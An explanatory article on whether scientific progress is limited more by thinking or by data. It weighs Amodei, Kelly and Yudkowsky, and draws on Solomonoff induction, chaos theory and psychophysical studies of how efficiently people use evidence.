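# Is scientific progress limited by thinking or by data, and how much could greater intelligence speed it up?

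## What would it mean for science to be limited by thinking or by data?

Scientists think about what the world might be like, and they measure it to find out. People who study the pace of science disagree about whether thinking or measurement limits progress. Some believe that scientists draw far too few conclusions from the evidence they already have, so greater intelligence would lead to discoveries much sooner. Others believe that most open questions will stay open until somebody runs the right experiment or builds the right instrument, no matter how intelligent scientists are.

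The answer matters for forecasts because artificial intelligence may make reasoning abundant. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, supposes that machines come to do nearly every computer-based scientific task better, faster and more cheaply than people, and asks what would limit science then. If science today mainly lacks good reasoning, such machines could bring cures and materials decades sooner. If it lacks measurements, they would mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested. The same uncertainty affects predictions of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists data among the factors that could slow this process and adds that the constraint varies substantially between domains.

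### Where the time goes

Researchers begin a project by choosing a problem. They form hypotheses, design a test to tell them apart, make the measurements, analyse them, check the result and then try to persuade other people of it. The order is loose, since a failed experiment may expose a flaw in the design and a surprising one may lead researchers to return to the literature.

Choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment and analysing the results mostly take thought. Measuring takes as long as the physical processes involved, such as cells growing or patients getting better or worse. Checking a proof takes mostly thought, but repeating an experiment takes about as long as the original did. Persuading others involves writing and reading, but much of the time is spent waiting.

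In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) divided biomedical research into nine tasks and classed only one, carrying out the experiment, as physical. Eight senior researchers then described projects they had led. The projects lasted 72 months on average, and the tasks classed as cognitive took 73% of the time.

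That figure is weaker evidence than it seems that thinking dominates even laboratory science, because the cognitive class includes ethics approval and publication. One study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite found that peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each review. Faster thinking would save some of those six hours, but it wouldn't shorten the rest of the wait unless journals changed how they work. The figure also rests on estimates from only eight people, all of whose projects had been published in high-impact journals.

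### Cognition, data and bottlenecks

Cognition here means the reasoning that goes into research, whether people or machines do it. It can grow in quality, in speed or in the number of minds. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) includes all three in its definition of "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and runs in millions of copies. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops AI systems.

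Better minds, faster minds and more minds would help science in different ways. A better mind may reach a hypothesis that no number of ordinary minds would have reached. A faster mind has the same ideas sooner, which helps only while other people are waiting for ideas. More minds can work on many problems at once, but they cannot easily divide up a single chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

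*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) builds on that last difficulty, arguing that machines can run routine work such as assays and compound screening in parallel, while insight has to come one step at a time. If routine work makes up 90% of scientific labour and insight 10%, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/0.1, or tenfold, even if the routine work took no time. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the gain from speeding up one part of a job. If the routine work went ten times faster, the whole would go 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3, times faster. The 90–10 split is an assumption, and much of what the paper counts as routine is laboratory work that other writers treat as the slow part.

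Data means what somebody has observed or measured, whether passively or by experiment. Someone who says a field needs "more data" can mean three different things. The field may need to get more out of observations that people already hold in journals, archives and notebooks. That takes both thinking and access. *Scaling Science* (2026) describes a mass of "dark data" that researchers cannot reach or can hardly reuse, and points out that selective reporting narrows the evidence further. The field may instead need new experiments with existing equipment, which take time, materials and money. Or it may need a new instrument because nobody can yet measure the quantity in question, and that may take years of engineering before the first reading.

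A bottleneck is the input that would speed progress most if it alone were increased. This definition compares the effects of adding a little more of each input. The question of which input matters more overall has no good answer, because science would stop if it lost either thought or observation. Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes. Economists call such inputs complementary.

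A worked example from Hebenstreit and colleagues shows how a bottleneck moves. They imagine a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of laboratory work that machines could speed up, and 3 months of biological waiting that nobody can shorten. Their formula is

total time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time,

with a separate acceleration factor for cognitive and for physical work. At the outset, doubling the speed of thought saves 12 months and doubling the speed of laboratory work saves 4.5, so cognition is the bottleneck. Now let thought run 100 times faster. The project takes 12.2 months. Doubling the speed of thought once more would save less than four days, while doubling the speed of the laboratory would still save 4.5 months. If laboratory work then goes 25 times faster too, the project shrinks to 3.6 months, and the fixed three months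 of biology, once 8% of the total, make up 83% of it. The formula leaves out one thing that better thinking might do, which is to make some of the experiments unnecessary.

The limits on progress differ by field. In pure mathematics, the problem, the candidate solutions and the decisive checks can all be handled on a computer, and DeBardeleben finds that cheap reasoning is already having effects there. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced when given about 4,000 open problems. Formalising, reviewing and absorbing the results then became the slow part. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise predicts that formal and theoretical disciplines will speed up first, and that others will follow as they find quicker ways to validate hypotheses.

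DeBardeleben imagines a different case, a search for a new material in which AI agents propose ten thousand compositions and use simulations to cut them to forty. The programme picks six to synthesise, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. Another ten thousand proposals would do little to help that programme, though they might help a different one in the same building.

The bottleneck also changes from decade to decade. The cost of reading a genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude in about twenty years, so geneticists may now be limited more by their ability to interpret sequences than by their ability to obtain them. Amodei, who has worked in biology, says biologists now have plenty of measurements but few that cleanly isolate the effect they care about.

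### Two opposed views

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, has argued about as strongly as anyone that science is limited by thinking. *That Alien Message* (2008) tells of a civilisation with an average IQ of 140 that receives a coded signal from flickering stars, at one bit per second, and over decades uses it to work out the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein "did not come within a million light-years" of using the evidence of the senses efficiently, and that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. Yudkowsky accepts that a given set of observations can support only so many conclusions, but thinks this limit is far above anything people have achieved.

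A story cannot establish this, since its author decides what the signal contains. *Einstein's Speed* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's essays, describes a real case in which Einstein reached general relativity with almost no new measurements. He asked what form a law of gravity must take if it resembles the other laws of physics, and so got more out of data that physicists already had. Yudkowsky cautions that people remember those who reasoned from scanty evidence and found the answer first, and that armchair reasoning has failed in some famous cases. This weakens the example as evidence about scientists in general. For everyday work, the essay recommends collecting every scrap of evidence unless experiments are very expensive or dangerous.

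Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, took the other side the same year in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on the blog The Technium. Kelly used "thinkism" to mean the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. The post criticized a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out protein folding in a few hours, orders custom proteins from online laboratories and has the beginnings of nanotechnology within days. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

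The post relies on three examples. Kelly argues that nobody will discover how cells age just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. The necessary experiments take "calendar time", meaning days, months or years, because their pace depends on the cell's metabolism. No AI could think over the records of past nuclear experiments and have working fusion a day later. And physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. In Kelly's view, computer simulation doesn't avoid this limit, because somebody has to test the simulation against the real thing, at the real thing's speed.

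The collider is the best of these examples, because if two theories predict the same results at every energy physicists have reached, analysing those results cannot show which is right. The argument about ageing is weaker, since Kelly asserts, without showing it, that the answer cannot be found in the very large existing literature. The fusion example is mostly an objection to the claim that it could happen "in a day". Kelly also concedes that a superhuman AI would accelerate science, and hopes the effect would be significant. By 2017, Kelly was describing thinkism as the fallacy that a lack of thinking power is the only thing holding back progress. Even if that is a fallacy, more thinking could still make science go ten times faster.

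*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, splits the dispute into two questions. The first is how hard it is for a given mind to reach a given conclusion from given data. The second is whether experiments can go faster than people are used to.

The reply suggests that a conclusion might need very little data. It cites a study in which half the respondents recognised a portrait of Napoleon only 6 by 7 pixels in size, about 168 bits of information. Human brains have specialised machinery for faces, and a mind with equally good machinery for scientific data might need equally little of it. The example is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because people who recognise Napoleon have seen thousands of faces and probably his too. The 168 bits only have to pick out something they already know, whereas a scientist looking for an unknown disease mechanism has no memory of it to match against the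 data.

*Think Twice* lists four remedies for slow experiments: run each one faster, get more out of each one, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones. Its best evidence is for running experiments in parallel, where a robotic screening machine tests 1,536 compounds at once with 23 nanolitres of each. Its case for choosing experiments well is a conjecture that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand.

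Working in parallel doesn't shorten an experiment that has a fixed waiting time. One researcher whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted had studied an effect three months after an intervention, and a thousand robots would have finished that study no sooner than one. These waits add up when there is serial dependence, meaning that one experiment must finish before anybody can design the next, so four such studies in a row take a year.

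Kelly and the reply, *Think Twice*, disagree less than their tone suggests. *Think Twice* accepts that science needs experiments, and Kelly accepts that intelligence would speed up science. They disagree about how many experiments good reasoning can make unnecessary, and how many of the rest have to be done one after another.

### Amodei's middle position

Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics, and applies it to intelligence to mean how much faster a task goes when only the intelligence applied to it increases. He expects these returns to vary by task and to depend on five limiting factors. He proposes this instead of two extreme views, that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and that it would add very little.

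The first item on the list is the speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, hardware and people all respond at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another, so a large project may have a minimum duration that no intelligence can reduce. The second is the need for data. Amodei, like Kelly, uses the example of particle physics, where physicists have many ingenious theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might do little better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The third is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors compound exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power makes forecasts only slightly longer. The fourth is constraints from humans, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials and people's unwillingness to change their habits. The last is physical laws,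 including the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

Human constraints on science, such as a regulator's timetable, fall outside the dispute over thinking and data, but they may still be large. Hebenstreit and colleagues questioned eight researchers, who all rated the scientific community's ability to assimilate new tools as at least a moderate limit on acceleration. Six called it major or crucial.

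Amodei's most distinctive claim is that intelligence can, over time, loosen limits that are fixed in the short run. It might find a way to learn from cell cultures what now requires live animals, build a larger particle accelerator, or improve the system of clinical trials. Amodei treats only physical laws as absolute. He therefore guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

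The claim makes the two sides of the dispute less separate than they first appear, since instruments are products of thought. But it can support a forecast only if we also know how fast thinking can remove the limits on data. An accelerator that takes fifteen years to build will give particle physicists no data in the next ten. Amodei acknowledges that the key question is how fast the limits are overcome and in what order.

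Amodei's view calls for some care because he heads Anthropic, an AI company that sells the input whose returns his essay rates highly. DeBardeleben, who expects laboratories and facilities to become the scarce resource, works at a national laboratory. The economist Tyler Cowen, who has no such product to sell, agreed with much of Amodei's essay in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a short post on the blog Marginal Revolution. But he expected slower progress because he thought human imperfections and present laws and institutions would limit it more than Amodei thinks.

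## How much can be learned in principle from a given set of data?

Mathematics can settle part of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Kelly. Probability theory sets the same limit on what any reasoner, however intelligent, can learn from a given set of observations. It is hard to tell how close scientists already are to that limit.

### Bayesian updating and the bit

Bayesian updating is a rule for changing beliefs in response to evidence. A reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior. After an observation, the reasoner multiplies each prior by the probability of that observation if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

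Suppose a biologist gives one theory of a disease a 10% chance and its only rival 90%, or odds of 1 to 9. An experiment then produces a result that is four times as probable if the first theory is true as it is if the rival is true. The odds become 4 to 9, so the first theory's probability rises to about 31%. If the result had been equally probable under both theories, the odds would have stayed at 1 to 9, however long the biologist thought about it.

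Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a reasoner starts with a billion equally likely hypotheses, a perfect test that splits them evenly leaves 500 million, the next leaves 250 million, and so on. Thirty such tests are enough to find the true one, because 2 to the 30th power is slightly more than a billion.

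Most real observations yield less than a bit. A test that gives the wrong answer 24% of the time yields about a fifth of a bit, so the reasoner needs around 150 such tests, and usually some more to be nearly certain. A badly chosen test can yield just as little even if it never errs. If only 3% of the hypotheses predict a "yes", the answer will almost always be "no", which removes just that 3%. A rare "yes" would remove the other 97%, but the average yield is still about a fifth of a bit. This is why Yudkowsky says in *That Alien Message* that one more bit cannot be *expected* to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

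A scientist may need 150 observations to answer a question for either of two reasons. If each observation contains one bit of relevant information and the scientist extracts only a fifth of it, a better reasoner would need only 30. If each contains only a fifth of a bit, no analysis will bring the number much below 150, although a better reasoner might think of a more informative test. Much of the dispute over whether thinking or data limits science is about which case is more common.

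### Solomonoff induction

The example began with a list of a billion hypotheses, but scientists have no such list to start from. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a way to start from every hypothesis a computer could express. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain the method and argue that it solves the problem of how to reason from observations.

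In Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis is a computer program that generates data, or the probabilities of data. Its prior probability is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it. Each extra bit halves the prior, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. The reasoner updates these probabilities as data arrive, and predicts the next observation by averaging the programs' predictions, weighted by how probable each program is. A program that just lists everything seen so far fits the data perfectly, but it is about as long as the data, so it gets almost no weight.

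The result is an ideal observer, a mathematically defined reasoner that makes the best possible use of given data and can serve as a standard for judging human reasoning. Nobody can run it, because it averages over infinitely many programs, with weights that depend on the length of the shortest program for each hypothesis, which no algorithm can find in general. Some programs also run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. A computer can produce better and better approximations, but it cannot determine how far they are from the exact answer. Rathmanner and Hutter compare the method to perfect chess, which would require searching every possible game but is still a useful standard for players who cannot do that.

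Solomonoff proved a limit on the method's total error when a computable process of complexity K produces the data. The error at each step is the squared difference between the probability that the reasoner predicted and the true one. Over an endless sequence, the expected total of these errors is at most about K × ln 2, or 0.69K. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* treats this limit as the main justification for using the method on long sequences that follow simple laws.

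In the simpler case of a process without randomness, the probabilities that the reasoner gives to wrong answers add up to at most 0.69K over the whole sequence, where K is the number of bits needed to describe the process. If K is 1,000, the total is at most 693. The reasoner can therefore give the right answer a probability of one half or less at most 1,386 times, even if the sequence never ends.

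K has to cover everything that shapes the data. For a video, that includes the scene and the camera as well as the law of gravity. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one complicated picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. The bound allows about a million errors in total. But nearly all the information in the first frame goes into learning the picture, and almost no errors remain after that, because "show the same picture again" is a very short rule.

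The guarantee is weaker for short sequences of data, because a program's length depends on the programming language. For any short sequence, somebody could design a language in which a continuation of their choice has the shortest program. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge this but point out that the effect fades as data accumulate. The choice of language also matters much less if the reasoner starts with existing scientific knowledge.

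Any real machine can only approximate the ideal reasoner, and even a close approximation may fail badly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a machine whose predictions are worse than the ideal by a total of η bits on average. In the worst case, its error grows in proportion to K + η × 2^K, where K is the complexity of the world in bits, so each additional bit of complexity doubles the second term. Their proof uses histories that the ideal reasoner considers very unlikely. Suppose a history has a probability of one in a million, and the machine's next 10,000 predictions after it are replaced with coin tosses. This adds at most 0.01 bits to the average error because the history is so improbable, but in a world where that history occurs, all 10,000 predictions are random guesses.

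Li and Teng also show that the damage is small, of order η, when averaged over all environments weighted by prior probability. A machine could therefore do very well on ordinary problems but badly in some unusual environments. This is a reason for caution about superintelligent scientists, because new phenomena are often found in such environments.

### Good predictions without the right law

Solomonoff's bound applies to prediction and doesn't guarantee that the reasoner will find the true law, because two laws that predict the same data also make the same errors. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this because they think only predictions matter for making decisions. Scientists often want the true law, since they hope to apply it to situations unlike those in which they found it.

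In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, for example, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best summarised its answers. Newton's formula divides the product of the two masses by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was close to Newton's, and three left out distance altogether.

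Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, varied how many of a planet's past positions a similar network could use. With the last 100, the network learned the size and shape of the planet's ellipse, much as Kepler had described orbits. With only the last two, it learned the forces, as in Newton's theory. The ellipse version gave better long-range forecasts, so anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would have chosen that version.

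Both networks fell far short of an ideal observer, partly because they analysed their data poorly. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law. But the data were also limited. In both sets of simulations the planets did not pull on one another, so ellipses described the orbits as well as Newton's law did. Evidence to favour Newton's law over ellipses would have had to come from somewhere else, such as two planets disturbing each other's paths or a stone falling to the ground.

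What can be learned from a data set depends on identifiability, meaning whether even a perfect analysis of the data could distinguish two hypotheses. If both hypotheses give the same probability to every observation in the data set, Bayesian updating never changes the odds between them. The simpler one remains more probable only because it had a higher prior probability.

### The argument of "That Alien Message"

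Yudkowsky's story describes what a patient civilisation could learn from very few observations. Each flicker of a star is one bit. The first batch of 4,194,304 bits takes about a month and a half to arrive, and then the stars stop flickering for ten years. The pattern nearly repeats every 32 bits and again every 16,384, so analysts arrange it as a grid of 32-bit cells with 512 columns and 256 rows.

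During that time two theories survive. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, a system of cells that change according to fixed rules. To guard against theories that only fit the data already seen, talented students look at just the first 32 rows and try to predict the other 224, and they arrive at the same two theories.

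The second grid rules out the leading automaton theories within 128 bits, and physicists begin working out how the objects move. The third, another ten years later, shows how the motion changes and forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would think of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might rank the theory below Newtonian mechanics. He reasons that the laws of physics are not very complicated, and that Riemann had invented the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it. He argues that people would do the same if they had ten years for each frame, and that even this would fall far short of what Solomonoff induction could do.

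A simple count of bits supports him. A webcam frame with a million pixels, at 24 bits each, holds 24 million bits before compression. Even if 99% of them are redundant, 240,000 remain, and 30 are enough to pick out one hypothesis in a billion. So a frame has enough raw bits, but they can help choose between theories of gravity only if some of them depend on which theory is true.

The story contains some evidence that data limits progress. A world full of geniuses spends ten years unable to choose between two theories, until two minutes of new signal let them decide. Its physicists also use mathematics and physics that people developed in a world with far richer data.

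A contest on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, tested the idea on a small scale. Readers had two weeks to work out what had produced a file of unexplained binary data, and *Alien Message Contest Solution* reports that they succeeded in two days. The underlying rule produced xy + 1, x − y and y − x from two numbers, x and y. The organiser counted the result as "one point for the power of intelligence", but thought the puzzle had been too easy. The numbers were in a standard computer format, and the file recorded the whole process, whereas scientists usually have a few measurements from a much larger system.

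*Challenge*, a follow-up puzzle, used a program of about the same length that took nearly ten minutes to run, and its creator expected nobody to solve it. Even if a law is short and the data are enough to determine it, it may be impossible to find in practice because there are too many candidates to try. Good encryption relies on this. Solomonoff induction would solve any such puzzle by trying every program, but no physical machine can do that.

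### Three frames of a falling apple

In a 2023 reply to the claim about the apple, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal agrees that the laws of physics are short and that a superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few frames. One image rules out a vast number of possible worlds. A second, in which the apple has turned slightly, might show that it is a solid three-dimensional object, because points near its centre have moved further across the picture than points near its edge. A third might reveal acceleration.

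After that, additional frames quickly become less informative. Once the reasoner is confident that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, the 21st frame adds almost nothing to the first 20. Better cameras don't necessarily help either, since even a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains no information about the room.

The more serious difficulty is that many explanations fit the same video. The camera might be inside a spaceship accelerating upwards, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything above it. To explain the fall by Newtonian gravity, the reasoner must assume an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple. A reasoner who favours simple hypotheses will always choose "things accelerate downwards" over Newtonian gravity if both predict the video equally well.

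The video also cannot show how gravity changes with distance. An apple that falls one metre gets closer to the Earth's centre by about one part in six million, which strengthens an inverse-square force by one part in three million, too small a change for any webcam to detect.

Could the reasoner instead watch two apples attract each other? titotal works through this case, but the published figures need a correction. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of

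F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing the force by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds each apple moves ½ × 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 10², or about 1.3 nanometres. titotal forgot to divide by the mass, so the acceleration in the post is roughly ten times too low. With nothing else acting on them, the apples would collide after about 30 hours, not the five days given in the post.

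The conclusion still holds, because if one pixel covers a millimetre, the movement is only about 1/750,000 of a pixel. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the gravitational force between the two apples. Henry Cavendish did measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed balls weighing up to 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out moving air.

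Yudkowsky's defenders can fairly reply that he claimed less than this. titotal takes him to mean that a superintelligence would find Newtonian gravity highly probable after three frames, but Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses it was considering. Everyday observations that fit Newton's law of gravity also fit general relativity, so they don't favour Newton. Newton's theory seems simpler to people, who learn flat geometry first, but the two theories might be about equally short to describe for a mind that finds curved geometry natural. Even the accelerating spaceship helps the defence a little, since Einstein used the fact that such acceleration feels like gravity as a starting point for his theory.

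titotal adds that someone programming a simulation of an apple would never bother to include relativity. That argument confuses two kinds of simplicity. Solomonoff induction penalises a law for being long to write down, and a law can be short but very slow to compute.

The best defence is that a picture of a falling apple contains information about much more than the fall. Shadows, colour fringes and the bending of light in water drops all carry information about optics. Somebody must also have built the camera, so the laws of nature have to allow for chemistry, apples and engineers. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could check which short sets of laws produce such a world, and pure Newtonian mechanics might not. This argument might well work for Solomonoff induction, but it supports the claim about a superintelligence much less, because a superintelligence would have to run on a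 physical computer and could not simulate every simple universe until it found one with apples.

The two sides also use different standards, one for considering a theory and the other for believing it. Solomonoff induction gives every computable law some weight before any data arrive, so it includes general relativity even without the video of the apple. Yudkowsky's claim is true in that sense. But to have a reason to believe general relativity, the reasoner needs an observation that the theory makes more probable than its rivals do. Suppose that "things accelerate downwards" takes 500 fewer bits to describe than general relativity together with an unseen planet, and that both predict the video equally well. General relativity then remains 2^500 times less probable, however many frames the reasoner sees.

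Thinking of a theory is useful even when existing observations can't show whether it is correct, because it can make the next observation far more informative. For example, only a physicist who has thought of general relativity has a reason to measure how far the Sun bends passing starlight, an angle of 1.75 arcseconds.

### Noise, missing contrasts and chaos

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) considers a mind with arbitrarily large computing power and memory that is still subject to the laws of physics. Any limit on this mind also applies to less powerful ones. Three of these limits matter here.

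Random noise is the mildest limit, because more data can reduce it. When errors are independent, the error of an average falls with the square root of the number of measurements, so making a result a thousand times more precise takes a million times as many measurements. If each ten-second video of the two apples measured their movement to within a millimetre, it would take more than half a trillion videos to make the error of the average as small as the movement. Even then the answer might be wrong, because two apples side by side change the flow of air around them. If that draws them together slightly, it will do so in every video, and averaging will not remove the effect.

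A lack of identifiability is a stricter limit, because more data of the same kind don't help at all and a different kind of observation is needed. For example, general relativity predicts that a clock one metre higher up runs faster by about one part in 10^16. No amount of webcam video of an apple would reveal this, but sufficiently precise clocks at different heights can.

Chaos limits what a reasoner can predict even when the laws are fully known. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. An initial error δ becomes about δe^(λt) after time t, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. If Δ is the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast remains useful for a time

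T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ).

The quantity 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows about 2.7-fold. If the tolerable error is a thousand times the initial one, the forecast lasts for ln 1,000, or about 6.9, Lyapunov times. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely raises the ratio to a million and doubles the forecast to 13.8 Lyapunov times. Another thousandfold improvement would add only about seven more. *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) concludes that greater accuracy "brings very little". *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) reports a convention that meaningful forecasts reach no further than two or three Lyapunov times.

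The formula does not include the forecaster's intelligence, so *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026), a survey of research on electricity grids, describes the result as an upper limit for any method of prediction. But researchers have to estimate λ from data and may get it wrong. One analysis of a rooftop solar panel found an exponent so close to zero that the panel's output should have been predictable almost indefinitely. According to the survey, this figure is doubtful because most of the variation came from the regular cycle of sunlight and was not really chaotic.

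The limit for weather may be tighter still. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) proposes that very small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in measurement would extend forecasts by less than the one before. For example, if the first tenfold improvement added two days to a forecast, the next one day, the next half a day, and so on, all the improvements together could never add more than four days. Today's forecasts may be well short of such a limit, which would leave room for better methods, including AI.

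Chaos also appears in much simpler systems. Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown as large as the bumper. Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

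One measurement of a pinball isn't enough to predict where it will be after 20 bounces, but a player can keep watching the ball, correct its path with the flippers, and steer it away from the bumpers. Heninger concludes in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that chaos limits how well any intelligence can play. As a critic replying on LessWrong pointed out, this doesn't follow, because the calculation describes a table with no player.

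## How efficiently do people use the evidence in front of them?

Psychologists can compare a person with an ideal observer when they know exactly what information the person received. They have done this most precisely with vision, because the experimenter makes the image and can calculate how much information it contains.

### Seeing a pattern in noise

In a typical experiment, a person looks at two patches of random speckle, like the picture on an untuned television, and says which one contains a faint pattern. The experimenter knows the pattern and the statistics of the speckle, and can therefore work out how often an ideal observer would choose correctly. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise*, a study of artificial medical scans, gives the usual measure of how well the person did:

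efficiency = (person's signal-to-noise ratio ÷ ideal observer's signal-to-noise ratio)².

The signal-to-noise ratio measures how far the pattern stands out from the speckle for that observer, and it can be calculated from the percentage of correct choices. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and the ideal observer would be right 88% of the time. On a bell curve, 80% of the area lies below a point 0.842 standard deviations above the mean, and 88% lies below a point 1.175 above it. The person's signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 0.842/1.175 of the ideal observer's, and squaring that fraction gives an efficiency of about 51%.

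The formula squares the ratio because precision improves with the square root of the amount of data. An efficiency of 51% therefore means that the ideal observer would need about half as much data to do as well as the person.

People use evidence efficiently in simple perceptual tasks. Burgess (1984) reviewed the experiments in *Statistical Efficiency Of Perceptual Decisions* and concluded that human decisions in such tasks come "very close to the theoretical limit". Chin and Burge (2019) found something similar when people judged speed in short films of natural scenes. They showed each film more than once to separate errors caused by the film, which should recur, from errors caused by random noise in the visual system, which may not. A model that made near-optimal use of the images, with some internal noise added, predicted how consistent people's answers would be.

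Efficiency drops sharply when the task changes slightly. In CT scans, the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated. An ideal observer would first filter the image to remove the correlation, but people can't, and their efficiency falls to about 20%. In *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise* (1995), Tjan, Braje and colleagues asked people to tell apart a wedge, a cone, a cylinder and a pyramid, each drawn from eight viewpoints. People's efficiency was only 3–8%, so an ideal observer could have done as well with that fraction of the data. One cause was uncertainty about where in the image to look.

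An observer can fall short of the ideal by ignoring some of the information or by using all of it imprecisely. Legge (1989) explains that experimenters can separate these causes by adding more noise to the image. As the noise increases, the observer's own imprecision matters less, but the loss from ignoring information stays the same. The distinction matters for science too, because a computer removes imprecision from a calculation but doesn't add any measurement that nobody thought to include.

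### Bookbags and poker chips

In the 1960s the American psychologist Ward Edwards studied how people revise stated probabilities. In the usual problem, one bag holds 700 red poker chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter tosses a coin to pick a bag, then draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How probable is it that they came from the mostly red bag?

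A red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red bag as from the other, so each red chip multiplies the odds in favor of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The remaining four red chips raise the odds from 1 to (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6, which is a 97% probability that the bag is the mostly red one.

Most people give a lower number. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, reported that people's changes of opinion were usually proportional to what Bayes's theorem requires, but too small. He called this conservatism. Roughly, people needed two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one should have. In the problem above, that would mean answers between 66% and 84%.

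People who give every chip a third of its proper weight would still bet on the same bag as an ideal observer, so his result is not an efficiency of 20–50% in the sense used for vision. They do worse at deciding when to stop drawing. To be 95% sure, an ideal observer needs four more chips of one colour than of the other. Conservative people wait for a lead of eleven, which takes nearly three times as many draws. A scientist with the same habit would reach the right conclusions but would repeat experiments that had already settled the matter.

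*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found that conservatism did not depend on the prior probabilities or on how many chips people had seen, but was smaller when each chip carried less information. Edwards thought that people understood what a single chip meant and erred mainly in combining it with the others. During the 1960s he directed research for the US Air Force on a system in which people would judge each piece of evidence and a computer would combine their judgements.

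Later psychologists questioned whether conservatism was really an error. *The Bayesian boom* recommends asking whether participants understood the task differently from the experimenter, and points out that many apparent biases look different once researchers do. For example, a participant might not quite trust the description of the bags. Someone who treated a 70–30 split as 60–40 would correctly arrive at about 84%. Such distrust could also explain why people were less conservative about weak evidence, since a small doubt about the experimenter weakens strong evidence more than weak evidence.

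Distrust is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Donnell and DuCharme's participants performed optimally after the experimenters told them the right answers, but they did not apply what they had learned to a different task. This seems to reflect the lack of a general method for combining evidence more than distrust.

Although people are sometimes too cautious, they often become too confident when their evidence is itself an uncertain inference. Suppose a shadow on the lungs appears in 90% of patients with a certain disease and 10% of those without it, and a physician reads X-rays correctly 80% of the time. If the patient had a 50% chance of having the disease before the X-ray, a physician who sees a shadow and assumes the reading is correct will raise that chance to 90%. Allowing for misreadings, the right figure is 74%. Scientific evidence usually involves several such inferences, so scientists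 may well be overconfident more often than too cautious.

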